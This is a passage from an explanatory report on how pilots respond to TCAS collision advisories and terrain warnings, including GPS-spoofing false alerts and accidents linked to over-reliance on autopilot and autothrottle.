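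When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate over a data link, so if one crew gets a command to climb, the other doesn't. An RA can also be a command to level off, keep the current vertical speed or avoid certain vertical speeds.

Under international standards, the pilot is expected to start responding to a first RA within 5 seconds, accelerating at a quarter of gravity. A climb or descend RA normally calls for 1,500 feet a minute, which takes another 3.1 seconds to reach from level flight. In the head-on example, an aircraft flown this way would move about 710 feet up or down before the closest approach. Each extra second before the pilot reacts reduces that distance by 25 feet.

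TCAS reassesses the threat every second. It may strengthen the command, reverse it if the other aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly, or weaken it once separation is sufficient. When the danger has passed, it announces "clear of conflict" and the crew return to their assigned altitude.

### Should a pilot obey an alert that is probably wrong?

Collision courses are so rare that even a good detector will give mostly false alerts. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the encounters close enough for an alert is a true collision course. The system detects 99 percent of these, but also gives an alert in 5 percent of the harmless encounters. These figures are invented, and 100,000 such encounters would turn out as follows:

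| | True collision course | Harmless encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 4,995 |
| No alert | 1 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts (about 2 percent) are correct, so a pilot who believed an alert only when it was more likely to be right than wrong would ignore them all.

But the pilot has to decide whether to climb, not whether to believe the alert. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is correct, *b* the probability that climbing then prevents the collision, *L* the harm done by a collision and *c* the cost of an unnecessary climb. Climbing is worthwhile when:

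*pbL* > *c*

If *b* is 90 percent, the climb is worthwhile as long as a collision is more than about 57 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. A collision easily meets that condition, because it could kill everyone on both aircraft, while a climb of a few hundred feet usually just burns some fuel, causes some discomfort and requires a call to the controller. An unnecessary climb could also take the aircraft into the path of a third one, but in this example obeying would still prevent more collisions than it caused unless nearly 2 percent of unnecessary climbs ended in a collision.

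The example probably exaggerates how often TCAS gives an alert. In Michalski and Drozdowski's records of more than a million encounters between nearby aircraft, at least one aircraft received an RA in 1,084 encounters, or about 1 in 1,000. Even so, most of those RAs can't have prevented a collision, because aircraft very rarely come so close that they would collide without one.

Shutting down an engine takes away half the thrust of a twin-engine airliner, and the crew may not be able to restore it quickly. Spending a few seconds checking the other signs of a fire does little harm. After an RA, however, a five-second check would reduce separation by 125 feet, and a look out of the window might not show whether the RA was correct. A pilot can therefore sensibly climb on an unverified RA but refuse to shut down an engine on an unverified fire message. Nearly all the pilots in the 1998 experiment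 shut down the engine on such a message.

Following a resolution advisory (RA) without checking it still counts as automation bias, and as a commission error if the RA is false. The airline has deliberately accepted some commission errors so that pilots respond faster.

### When the controller gives a different instruction

IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to tell the controller immediately if the RA takes them away from their clearance. Ground proximity, stall and windshear warnings take priority over an RA.

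The main reason for this rule is that TCAS has coordinated the two crews' commands. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. The controller can see more traffic and knows what each aircraft intends to do, but his radar picture is several seconds old, and he may not know that either crew has an RA until they tell him.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes how easily a controller's instruction can conflict with TCAS. An ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 were flying towards each other in cloud, both at about 7,000 feet. The controller was busy with another conflict and did not tell the 737 to descend until the two aircraft were slightly less than 5 nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, both aircraft received coordinated RAs. TCAS told the ATR to descend too, and its pilot followed the command and told the controller.

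Two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in this way on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but used the flight number of a Boeing 747, which was climbing. The 747's captain began to descend. TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew followed the command, but the 747's captain continued down, so both were descending towards the same point. The pilots avoided a collision by sight at the last moment. The 747's violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people on board.

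On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had been at 36,000 feet. The only controller at the radar was working two positions while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

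When TCAS commanded a climb, the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction, which he then urgently repeated. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not simply break a clear rule by continuing to descend. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, is better at reversing its commands when one aircraft isn't following them.

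The crews who descended trusted a person over a correct automated command, so neither case involved automation bias. A general warning not to trust automation too much would have been bad advice for them.

### How do researchers score a pilot's response?

TCAS can prevent a collision only if someone flies the manoeuvre it commands. *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* calls pilots' responses the single most important factor in the system's performance. It introduces guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, for airlines that want to check their crews' responses using flight recorder data.

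Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL applied it to a year of radar data instead. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first RAs, or about one per 7,000 hours. They analysed the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds, except for 144 whose speed limits were missing from the radar messages.

Method A follows the guidance strictly, comparing the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the RA with the speed the RA requires. But a pilot can respond correctly and still fail this test. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when it receives a command to climb. After 5 seconds to react and 3 seconds at the standard acceleration, it will still be descending at about 550 feet a minute. Method A can classify this as flying in the opposite direction.

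Method B starts from the vertical speed when the RA began and calculates the speed the pilot could have reached by the time of assessment, given the standard reaction time and acceleration. It allows an error of 300 feet a minute. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

| Response 8 seconds after the RA | Airlines, Method A | Airlines, Method B | All aircraft, Method A | All aircraft, Method B |
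|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 59% | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 25% | 30% | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 6% | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 30% | 1% | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The 34 percent figure for opposite responses is misleading on its own, though IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, cites it as part of an alarming trend. About 90 percent of the responses that Method A scored as opposite were to level-off commands. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the opposite cases were late responses, in which the pilot was still climbing or descending after 8 seconds but levelled off later. One pilot took more than 20 seconds to comply, which is much too slow but a different mistake from climbing when TCAS commands a descent.

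Method B therefore better measures whether pilots understood the command. IATA recommends it to airlines and planned to add it to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. Airborne recordings should also be more accurate than radar. The radar system updated its tracks every 4 seconds, so an RA may have begun up to 4 seconds before the researchers started timing the response. This would make pilots look faster than they were, though lag in the calculated vertical speed would make them look slower.

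### Which commands do pilots follow least well?

Level-off commands made up nearly two-thirds of the RAs. TCAS typically issues them when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. By Method B, airline crews responded correctly to 67 percent of these commands, but to only 34 percent of commands to climb or descend. They made no measurable response to 15 percent of the climb and descend commands, and went the wrong way in 5 cases out of 186.

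Pilots responded correctly least often when their aircraft were already level. Among all operators, 38 level aircraft received a command to climb or descend. After 8 seconds, only 2 of the pilots were responding correctly, and 24 had made no measurable response. More time might not have helped much. Under Method B, pilots were responding correctly to 21 percent of the 91 climb commands still active after 12 seconds, compared with 30 percent of all climb commands at 8 seconds.

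Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that pilots comply better when an RA matches the direction they are already moving. This was true of climb commands, which 40 percent of climbing crews and 25 percent of descending crews followed correctly. But climbing crews followed descend commands more often than descending crews did, at 43 percent compared with 37 percent. The figures therefore don't clearly support the idea that the Japan Airlines and Tupolev crews faced an especially difficult kind of command, though the radar study didn't cover crews whose controllers were giving them a different instruction.

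Weak responses matter because they leave the aircraft closer together. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at 38 encounters in which a crew received a single command to climb or descend and the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Pilots did not respond in 26 of them, according to Method B. The vertical gap in those cases averaged 297 feet for climb commands and 250 feet for descend commands, and the smallest was 24 feet. When pilots followed the command, the averages were 625 and 393 feet, but there were only seven such cases. The comparison also leaves out encounters where a good response produced a gap of 1,000 feet or more, so it may understate the benefit of complying.

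Pilots sometimes fly with RAs unavailable and don't realise it. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 spent at least 5 minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. The researchers believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, although a faulty transponder can look the same on radar. The display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so a crew could easily assume they were safe because they had received no RA, when TCAS could not have issued one.

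American studies have also found low compliance. Londner and Moss's *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* cites a radar study in which US pilots complied with 41 percent of climb commands and 59 percent of descend commands. We can't compare these rates directly with the European ones, because the traffic and the rules differ. Many American RAs involve small private aircraft at low altitude. US rules also let crews decline an RA if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it, so some of the recorded non-compliance was probably allowed.

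Simulations of collision-avoidance systems usually use the same probability of pilot response for every encounter. Londner and Moss, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, point out that if pilots respond less often in certain kinds of encounter, the simulations can underestimate the risk in those encounters. They therefore used radar recordings to build a model in which the probability of a response depends on the circumstances.

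### Why do pilots hold back?

In the European study, pilots responded poorly to RAs at high altitude as well as at low altitude. Aircraft close faster at high altitude and are harder to see in time, which casts doubt on the common explanation that pilots ignore low-altitude RAs because they can see the other aircraft. The study didn't investigate pilots' reasons.

Pilots may think a level-off command is unnecessary, though it isn't exactly a false alarm. They know they are about to level off 1,000 feet from the other aircraft, whereas TCAS detects only that the two are converging quickly. A pilot who has levelled off safely after several of these RAs might respond more slowly to the next one, although at one RA in 7,000 hours, it would take many years to learn this from experience.

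In an experiment with more frequent alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots track a target with a joystick while an imperfect aid warned them about conflicting traffic. When the aid was set to miss fewer conflicts but give more false alerts, the pilots complied less, but they tracked the target better and identified conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alerts are justified because missed conflicts have serious consequences.

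Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found more harm from false alarms. They gave 32 students a tracking task and a hard-to-read gauge. Students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at detecting failures than those whose aid missed failures or those with no aid. In the false-alarm group, 40 of the 72 alarms were genuine. The students agreed with 93 percent of the genuine alarms and only 35 percent of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge rather than ignoring the alarms. They had at least 18 seconds to check. The same caution would be dangerous after an RA, when a pilot should start moving the controls within 5 seconds.

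Pilots may also depart from a command because it conflicts with how they read the traffic display. Pritchett studied this problem in simulator experiments on aircraft approaching parallel runways. A traffic display shows the other aircraft from above, with its relative altitude as a small number. A pilot may doubt a command to climb if the other aircraft appears about to pass to one side, or if turning seems better. But TCAS measures direction much less accurately than distance, so a small sideways gap on the screen is poor evidence that the two aircraft will miss each other.

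Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, while a training programme was effective. This is some evidence that the display is not the main reason pilots fail to comply, although a different redesign might have worked.

Their results also show that the compliance rate depends heavily on how it is measured. The pilots fully complied in 68 percent of the simulator runs, but on average they complied for 96.6 percent of the time an RA was active. A run would not count as full compliance if the pilot briefly let the vertical speed leave the required range, even if the lapse barely reduced the time in compliance. Neither figure is directly comparable with a radar reading taken 8 seconds after the command.

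The wording of a command can mislead pilots too. Before version 7.1, TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, and some pilots increased it instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off".

### False commands near Washington

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington National Airport received TCAS alerts about aircraft that weren't there, and some abandoned their approaches. A month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

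Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment nearby. He said the equipment used a radio band close to that of TCAS, and that the Federal Aviation Administration had previously warned both organisations about interference. This explanation is plausible because TCAS detects other aircraft only by their radio replies.

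The crews who obeyed these commands made commission errors only in a technical sense. They had no quick way to know that the traffic was false, and an unnecessary second approach is much less serious than a possible collision. The decision is harder for a crew who hear over the radio that several aircraft ahead have had false alerts. They have good reason to think theirs is false too, as do crews who repeatedly get false terrain warnings at the same airport. But there is still real traffic during interference, and a genuine RA would look the same from the cockpit.

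## Do pilots respond to terrain warnings?

When pilots respond to a terrain warning, the most common delay before they start to raise the nose is about two seconds, according to recordings from the warning equipment. But those recordings leave out the slowest responses, and investigators have found crews who kept descending through a warning or switched it off. More recently, fake satellite signals have caused many false terrain warnings. Pilots' representatives fear that crews will start to ignore real ones, but no one has yet reliably measured whether they have.

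### How the equipment detects terrain

The original ground proximity warning system (GPWS) measured height with a radio altimeter and gave a warning if the aircraft was closing on the ground too quickly for its height. It also warned of other dangers, such as a descent just after takeoff or a low approach with the landing gear up.

Because the radio altimeter points downwards, GPWS could not detect a mountain until the ground below began to rise. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 240 knots, 1,500 feet above a plain, and reaches a slope that rises one foot for every four feet forward. Its height above the ground shrinks by about 100 feet a second, so it will hit the slope in about 15 seconds. GPWS takes some of that time to detect the change, and the crew and aircraft need the rest to respond. If the slope is a cliff, there may be no warning. GPWS could also miss a descent into the ground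 short of the runway, because an aircraft with its gear and flaps down seems to be landing normally.

The same design produced unnecessary warnings. When an aircraft on a normal approach crosses a hill, its height above the ground can shrink quickly even though it will clear the top easily.

TAWS, the successor to GPWS, looks ahead using stored maps of terrain, obstacles and runways. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) describes Honeywell's version, the EGPWS. Its computer projects two zones ahead of the aircraft, and gives a caution if terrain enters one and a warning if it enters the other. It also sets a minimum height around each runway to guard against landing short. The aircraft's position ideally comes from GPS, and the computer combines GPS altitude with other measurements to reduce the effect of a wrongly set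 altimeter.

TAWS gives earlier warnings, but its maps can be wrong. Honeywell analysed EGPWS recordings from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. Nearly half of the alerts based on the stored maps occurred because the database lacked the destination runway. Often, the airline hadn't installed the latest update. About 2 percent came from a premature descent or flight towards terrain or an obstacle. IATA did not check Honeywell's data independently. If the figures are right, most of these alerts were unnecessary, as most collision-avoidance commands are.

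### When may a crew check first?

IATA advises pilots flying at night or in cloud to act on any terrain caution or warning immediately, without stopping to diagnose it. For a "pull up" warning, the pilot disconnects the autopilot, applies maximum thrust and raises the nose until the aircraft is close to its stall warning. The crew keep climbing until the warning stops and they know they are safe. They should not turn while climbing unless they can see the terrain or have good reason to think a turn is safer.

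The guidance *Response to a "PULL UP" Warning* gives a nose-up angle of around 20 degrees for most aircraft. Pilots should retract the speed brakes at once but leave the landing gear where it is, because opening the gear doors adds drag and makes the climb shallower.

In daylight or good visibility, IATA still expects the crew to correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe. Some airlines' manuals do not require a pull-up if the crew are definitely above the minimum safe altitude, or if they are on a stable final approach below 1,000 feet with the runway in sight and the landing checklist complete. They must recognise either situation at a glance, without stopping to investigate.

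An altitude check can also be wrong. The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) describes a training scenario, based on an event in Paris, in which pilots fly an approach with the wrong altimeter setting. Their instruments show them on the correct path while the aircraft is dangerously low. A crew who dismissed a terrain warning because of the altimeter would be relying on a false reading.

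### How quickly do pilots respond?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) raised the problem of slow responses in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* (1981). In May 1978, a Boeing 727 near Pensacola, Florida, kept descending for nine seconds while its ground proximity warning system sounded a "pull up" warning. The flight engineer then switched the warning off because he mistakenly believed someone had ordered him to, and the aircraft crashed into the water. The NTSB believed that a timely response would have prevented the crash.

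In April 1980, another 727 hit a ridge on Tenerife five seconds after a "pull up" warning. The pilot applied full thrust and reversed his turn, but he did not climb. The NTSB treated both accidents as support for a "delayed response syndrome", but this pilot acted within the five seconds, and his main mistake was choosing the wrong manoeuvre. Performance data showed that the aircraft could have cleared the ridge if the climb had begun when the warning did, but that calculation allows no time for a pilot to react.

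A Boeing paper quoted by the NTSB found that pilots normally respond to a critical warning in 1 to 4 seconds, but flight and voice recorders showed delays of 5 to 15 seconds or more after a "pull up" warning from the ground proximity warning system (GPWS). Those recordings probably came mostly from flights that had gone wrong, so pilots may usually have responded faster. Boeing gave two reasons for the delays. Early GPWS equipment had produced unwanted warnings on as many as one approach in ten, so crews learned to check their instruments first. Most warnings also came while a controller was guiding the aircraft by radar, when crews did not expect to be near terrain.

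Some airlines had not given their pilots clear instructions. The NTSB examined the procedures of 12 airlines and found that eight required an immediate pull-up, but only five of the eight explained how to fly it. Three others told crews to start changing the flight path immediately and continue until the warning stopped, and one let them hold back if the warning was obviously a malfunction or they were clearly not in danger. DeCelles was still describing delayed responses to GPWS warnings in 1991.

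Recordings from 18 million flights seem to show much faster responses. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports an analysis by Ishihara, of Honeywell, who counted a response when the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees after the alert. The most common response time was two seconds. Response times and rates were similar for most alerts, although Ishihara had expected pilots to respond sooner and more often to "pull up" than to a caution.

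These figures don't show that pilots had become faster since Boeing's paper. The equipment stopped recording 10 seconds after each alert, so a pilot who responded after 15 seconds would have counted as not responding. Some apparent responses may also have been ordinary landings, because two-thirds of the alerts for descending too fast occurred below 200 feet, and a pilot about to land raises the nose anyway.

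The response rates are also hard to interpret because the recordings didn't include the time of day or the weather. Ishihara pointed out that many alerts may have occurred in daylight and good visibility, when standard procedures did not require a response. A pilot who saw the hill and carried on would look the same in the data as one who ignored a warning in cloud.

Meikle, who leads NBAA's working group on terrain accidents, doubts that visibility makes much difference to whether pilots respond. He says response rates in the data his group reviewed are "generally quite poor", whether by day or night and in visual or instrument conditions. NBAA's announcement gives no rates, and the finding concerns business aviation, so we can't apply it directly to airline crews. NBAA has begun asking pilots why they don't respond promptly. Meikle suggests some pilots think they have more time than they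 do, or don't believe the warning.

### Why have terrain accidents become rarer?

NBAA credits TAWS with a 98 percent drop over two decades in airline accidents and incidents in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground. Wiener and Curry had already credited the original GPWS with a dramatic drop in such accidents. TAWS very probably prevented many accidents, because it warns of terrain that GPWS could not detect in time.

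But other things changed over the same period. Navigation became more accurate, more approaches gave pilots continuous guidance on their height, and airlines taught crews to abandon unstable approaches and challenge each other's mistakes. Controllers also gained computers that alert them when an aircraft is too low. US airlines had to install TAWS by 2005, so its installation there can't be the main cause of a fall since about 2006, although later improvements to the software and databases may have helped. IATA makes the more cautious claim that TAWS contributed "directly or indirectly" to the reduction.

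The terrain display may also have prevented accidents by showing pilots high ground before any alert was necessary. In 65 percent of the cases Honeywell examined, neither pilot had selected this display before the alert. We can't infer from this how many crews used the display in general, because if it helps pilots stay away from terrain, crews who use it will have fewer alerts and appear less often in the data.

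### Mount Salak and Karachi

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight from Jakarta struck Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The crew had descended to 6,000 feet and begun a right-hand circle. According to FlightGlobal, the captain, who was flying, became distracted by a long conversation unrelated to the flight and did not keep turning, so the aircraft headed towards the mountain.

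*SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012* reports that the first terrain warning sounded 38 seconds before impact. Over 18 seconds, the system issued one "terrain ahead, pull up" warning, followed by six "avoid terrain" warnings. The captain assumed there was a problem with the system's database and inhibited it with about 20 seconds remaining.

His explanation had some basis, since database errors did cause many false alerts. But he had no evidence that this alert was one of them, and he could have climbed first and investigated afterwards. Lacagnina (2013), in *Circle of Confusion*, reports that the investigators also cited the crew's unfamiliarity with the nearby mountains. A pilot who doesn't know there is a mountain ahead may more readily believe that the database is wrong.

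The crew of Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303 had a different reason to carry on, because they could see where they were going. On 22 May 2020, their Airbus A320 was approaching Karachi in daylight and good visibility. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, it was at about 9,000 feet when it was 15 nautical miles from touchdown, and it should have been at 3,000. Reaching the runway from there meant losing about 600 feet per nautical mile, nearly twice as much as on a normal approach.

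The crew of a PIA A320 approaching Karachi on May 22nd 2020 extended the landing gear early, which adds drag, but retracted it about 5 miles out. Several warnings followed, including ground proximity alerts, but the crew continued. The aircraft touched down on its engines. The crew took off again, but the damaged engines lost their oil and both failed, according to AeroInside's *PIA A320 at Karachi on May 22nd 2020*. The aircraft crashed in a residential area, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground.

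The official causes include failure to follow standard procedures and disregard of the controller's instructions, so the crew ignored more than automated warnings. They may have thought a ground proximity alert was irrelevant because they could see the runway and intended to land on it. But seeing the runway doesn't show whether the wheels are down, and the approach was too unstable to qualify for the usual exception for crews who can see the runway. Neither this crew nor the Superjet's captain showed automation bias, since they acted against correct automated warnings.

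### How a false position causes a false warning

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger fake signals, which the receiver uses as if they were real. Armed forces use both methods against drones and missiles, and the interference also reaches nearby airliners.

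Aviation Week's *Spoofing* describes how the receiver then passes the false position, time and altitude to other aircraft systems. TAWS looks up the terrain at the false position and compares it with the aircraft's calculated height. If the false position is among mountains, or the calculated height is too low, TAWS may warn of terrain ahead when there is none.

Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, describe an American Airlines captain who heard a "pull up" warning at 32,000 feet over Pakistan. That is higher than any mountain on Earth, so a false position alone couldn't have caused the warning. TAWS was probably also using a false altitude. The captain knew the warning was wrong, and he was right not to rely on it, because a steep climb at full thrust could have brought the aircraft close to a stall or into the path of traffic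 1,000 feet above.

Spoofing can also suppress a real warning. If the false position is over the sea or a plain, TAWS may give no alert as the aircraft approaches a mountain. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup, an industry group that studied the problem in 2024, reported that TAWS doesn't work correctly after spoofing, even once the real signals return. A crew could therefore encounter spoofing in cruise and still have an unreliable TAWS on approach.

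Some pilots respond by inhibiting the terrain function. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), an airline pilot describes doing this to silence the alarms, and navigating by ground beacons "like it's the 1970s". The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to inhibit only the look-ahead function, at cruise altitude, and only if they have an approved procedure. Warnings based on the radio altimeter should still work, but the crew have roughly the protection of the original GPWS until they switch the look-ahead function back on.

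Regulators and industry bodies mostly advise crews to recognise interference early and check their position by other means. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA's guide lists false terrain warnings, clock shifts and disagreements between position sources as signs of interference. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends that crews compare their position with ground beacons and inertial navigation, tell the controller, and fly approaches that don't depend on satellites. It also recommends that air traffic services maintain the computers that alert controllers to low aircraft. These computers use the pressure altitude from the aircraft's transponder, so a false satellite altitude doesn't affect them.

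This advice helps a crew who suspect interference before a warning sounds. A crew who hear "pull up" near the ground, at night or in cloud, still have no time to work out whether the warning is false, and climbing remains the safer choice.

### Are pilots losing trust in the warnings?

Interference has certainly become more common. IATA recorded 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The latest figures count different things:

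| Source | Period | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 2025 (provisional) | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 57.1 |
| EASA, from RNT Foundation | 2025 | Spoofing incidents | About 6,000 |
| Hunt | April 2026 | Flights affected by GPS interference each day | About 900 |
| Finland, from Mondo | January and February 2026 | Reports of interference | 421 |

None of these figures can be read as a count of false terrain warnings, because a signal loss may cause no terrain warning and one spoofed flight may have several. Reports also miss many events. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), from a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, relays an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reported. The Finnish figure works out at about 210 reports a month, up from 142 a month in 2025, based on the total of 1,704 in Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026).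 Part of that rise may have come from pilots becoming more willing to report interference.

The share of spoofing incidents near the ground matters more for safety than the total. RNT Foundation reports that a quarter of the 2025 incidents in EASA's count occurred on approach. A crew at 32,000 feet can safely dismiss a terrain warning after looking at the altimeter, but the same habit could be fatal on approach.

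Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that false warnings are becoming normal and that he fears pilots will lose trust in critical safety systems. RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024) reports a poll of 2,000 flight crew in which 70 percent rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. The FAA's guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts as possible effects. These sources show what people expect or fear, but not how pilots have responded to genuine warnings.

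The fear is reasonable, because Boeing blamed the slow responses of the GPWS era partly on frequent unwanted warnings. But Boeing didn't compare these crews with crews who had received few unwanted warnings. The problem also predates the recent interference. IATA (2022) warned that alerts caused by inaccurate databases could lead crews to treat ignoring EGPWS as normal, and found that some airlines told crews to dismiss EGPWS alerts in certain circumstances.

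In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, according to KION, and their aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan. Mondo reports that interference contributed by preventing a landing at Grozny but was not the primary cause. The crash is therefore not evidence that repeated false warnings led pilots to ignore a genuine terrain warning, although it is sometimes cited as an example of that danger.

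In February 2026, IATA reported a proposal to analyse EGPWS activations linked to jamming and spoofing during arrivals and departures. To detect a loss of trust in the warnings, researchers would need to separate genuine warnings from false ones and compare the responses of crews who often fly through interference with those of crews who rarely do. Genuine warnings are rare, so researchers might need data from many airlines over several years.

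## What have accident investigations found about reliance on automation?

In six well-known accidents between 1972 and 2021, investigators found that the crew had left the automation to control height, attitude or speed and reacted too late when it stopped doing so. In a seventh, near Cali in Colombia, the crew selected the wrong radio beacon and the aircraft turned towards it. Investigators can usually establish that a crew missed something, but rarely that they missed it because they trusted the automation.

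### Trouble that the autopilot hid

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, were about to land at Miami when the light confirming that the nose gear was down failed to come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude and turned their attention to the light. The autopilot then stopped holding altitude, probably because a pilot pushed lightly on the control column, and the aircraft began a slow descent. The altimeters showed the descent, and a half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was about 250 feet low, but nobody reacted. About a minute and a half after the chime, the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

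The NTSB concluded that the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in the Everglades in 1972, failed to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes because they were preoccupied with a landing gear light. Distraction alone could explain this, but the autopilot at least made it possible for everyone to look away, since a pilot flying by hand would have had to keep looking at the instruments.

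An autopilot can also hide a problem by correcting for it. If an engine on one wing loses thrust, the aircraft swings and starts to roll towards that side. An autopilot that can't move the rudder keeps the wings level by turning the control wheel the other way. The flight path looks normal until the autopilot can't turn the wheel any further.

The NTSB found that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed to the loss of control of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. It blamed the accident on the captain's failure to monitor the instruments. The outer right engine lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the altitude, so the speed fell, and it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left. The crew had a few minutes to notice the off-centre wheel, but they were concentrating on the engine and the falling speed,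 and the captain did not use the rudder to counter the uneven thrust. When he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over to the right and dived. In cloud, the pilots mistook the extreme attitude on their displays for an instrument failure. The captain recovered at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco, with two people seriously injured.

On 9 January 2021, Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, was climbing out of Jakarta and turning right to avoid weather. According to FlightGlobal, the thrust levers began to move apart as it passed 8,100 feet. The faulty autothrottle was pulling the left lever back while the right one stayed where it was. Eventually the left engine was turning at 34 percent and the right at about 92 percent. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to resist the roll towards the weaker left engine. Since the crew had selected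 a right turn, a wheel held to the right may have looked normal.

The aircraft rolled left instead. Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash* reports that a "bank angle" warning sounded at 37 degrees of left bank, and that the bank then went past 45 degrees. KNKT's *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022) puts the start of the descent at 10,700 feet, 23 seconds before the aircraft hit the sea. All 62 people on board died. The crew had more than those 23 seconds to notice the levers, because the aircraft climbed 2,600 feet after the split began, which would take about a minute at a typical 2,000 to 3,000 feet a minute.

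KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, concluded that the pilots had enough time to notice the uneven thrust from the engine readings, the lever positions and the roll angle (TimesLIVE, *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash*, 2022). KNKT thought complacency and confirmation bias may have contributed. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* describes the confirmation bias as the belief that the aircraft was turning right as commanded. The position of the wheel makes this plausible, but the investigators inferred what the pilots believed mainly from what the aircraft did. They had no recording of the captain's voice, which The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* says made it hard to analyse what happened in the cockpit.

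### Speed left to the autothrottle

The autothrottle problems on the Sriwijaya Air aircraft went back to 2013. Scandinavian Airlines Flight 901, a DC-10, also had an autothrottle with a history of faults when it approached New York's Kennedy airport on 28 February 1984. The autothrottle did not slow the aircraft to the 168 knots the crew had selected, and the airspeed indicators showed the excess. The aircraft touched down about 4,700 feet along an 8,400-foot runway, ran off the end and stopped in a tidal inlet. All 177 people on board survived. The NTSB blamed the crew's disregard for speed-monitoring procedures, their decision to land instead of going around, and their overreliance on an autothrottle that had recently malfunctioned.

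Wiener and Curry guessed that moderately reliable equipment might be the most insidious. That fits the two accidents better than the explanation that pilots stop checking a system because it never fails, which fits neither. However, a fault recorded in a maintenance log doesn't necessarily make the next crew suspicious, because they may not have read the entry or may have assumed that the mechanics had fixed the problem.

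The best-documented case is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 that stalled and crashed 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) reconstructs the approach almost second by second.

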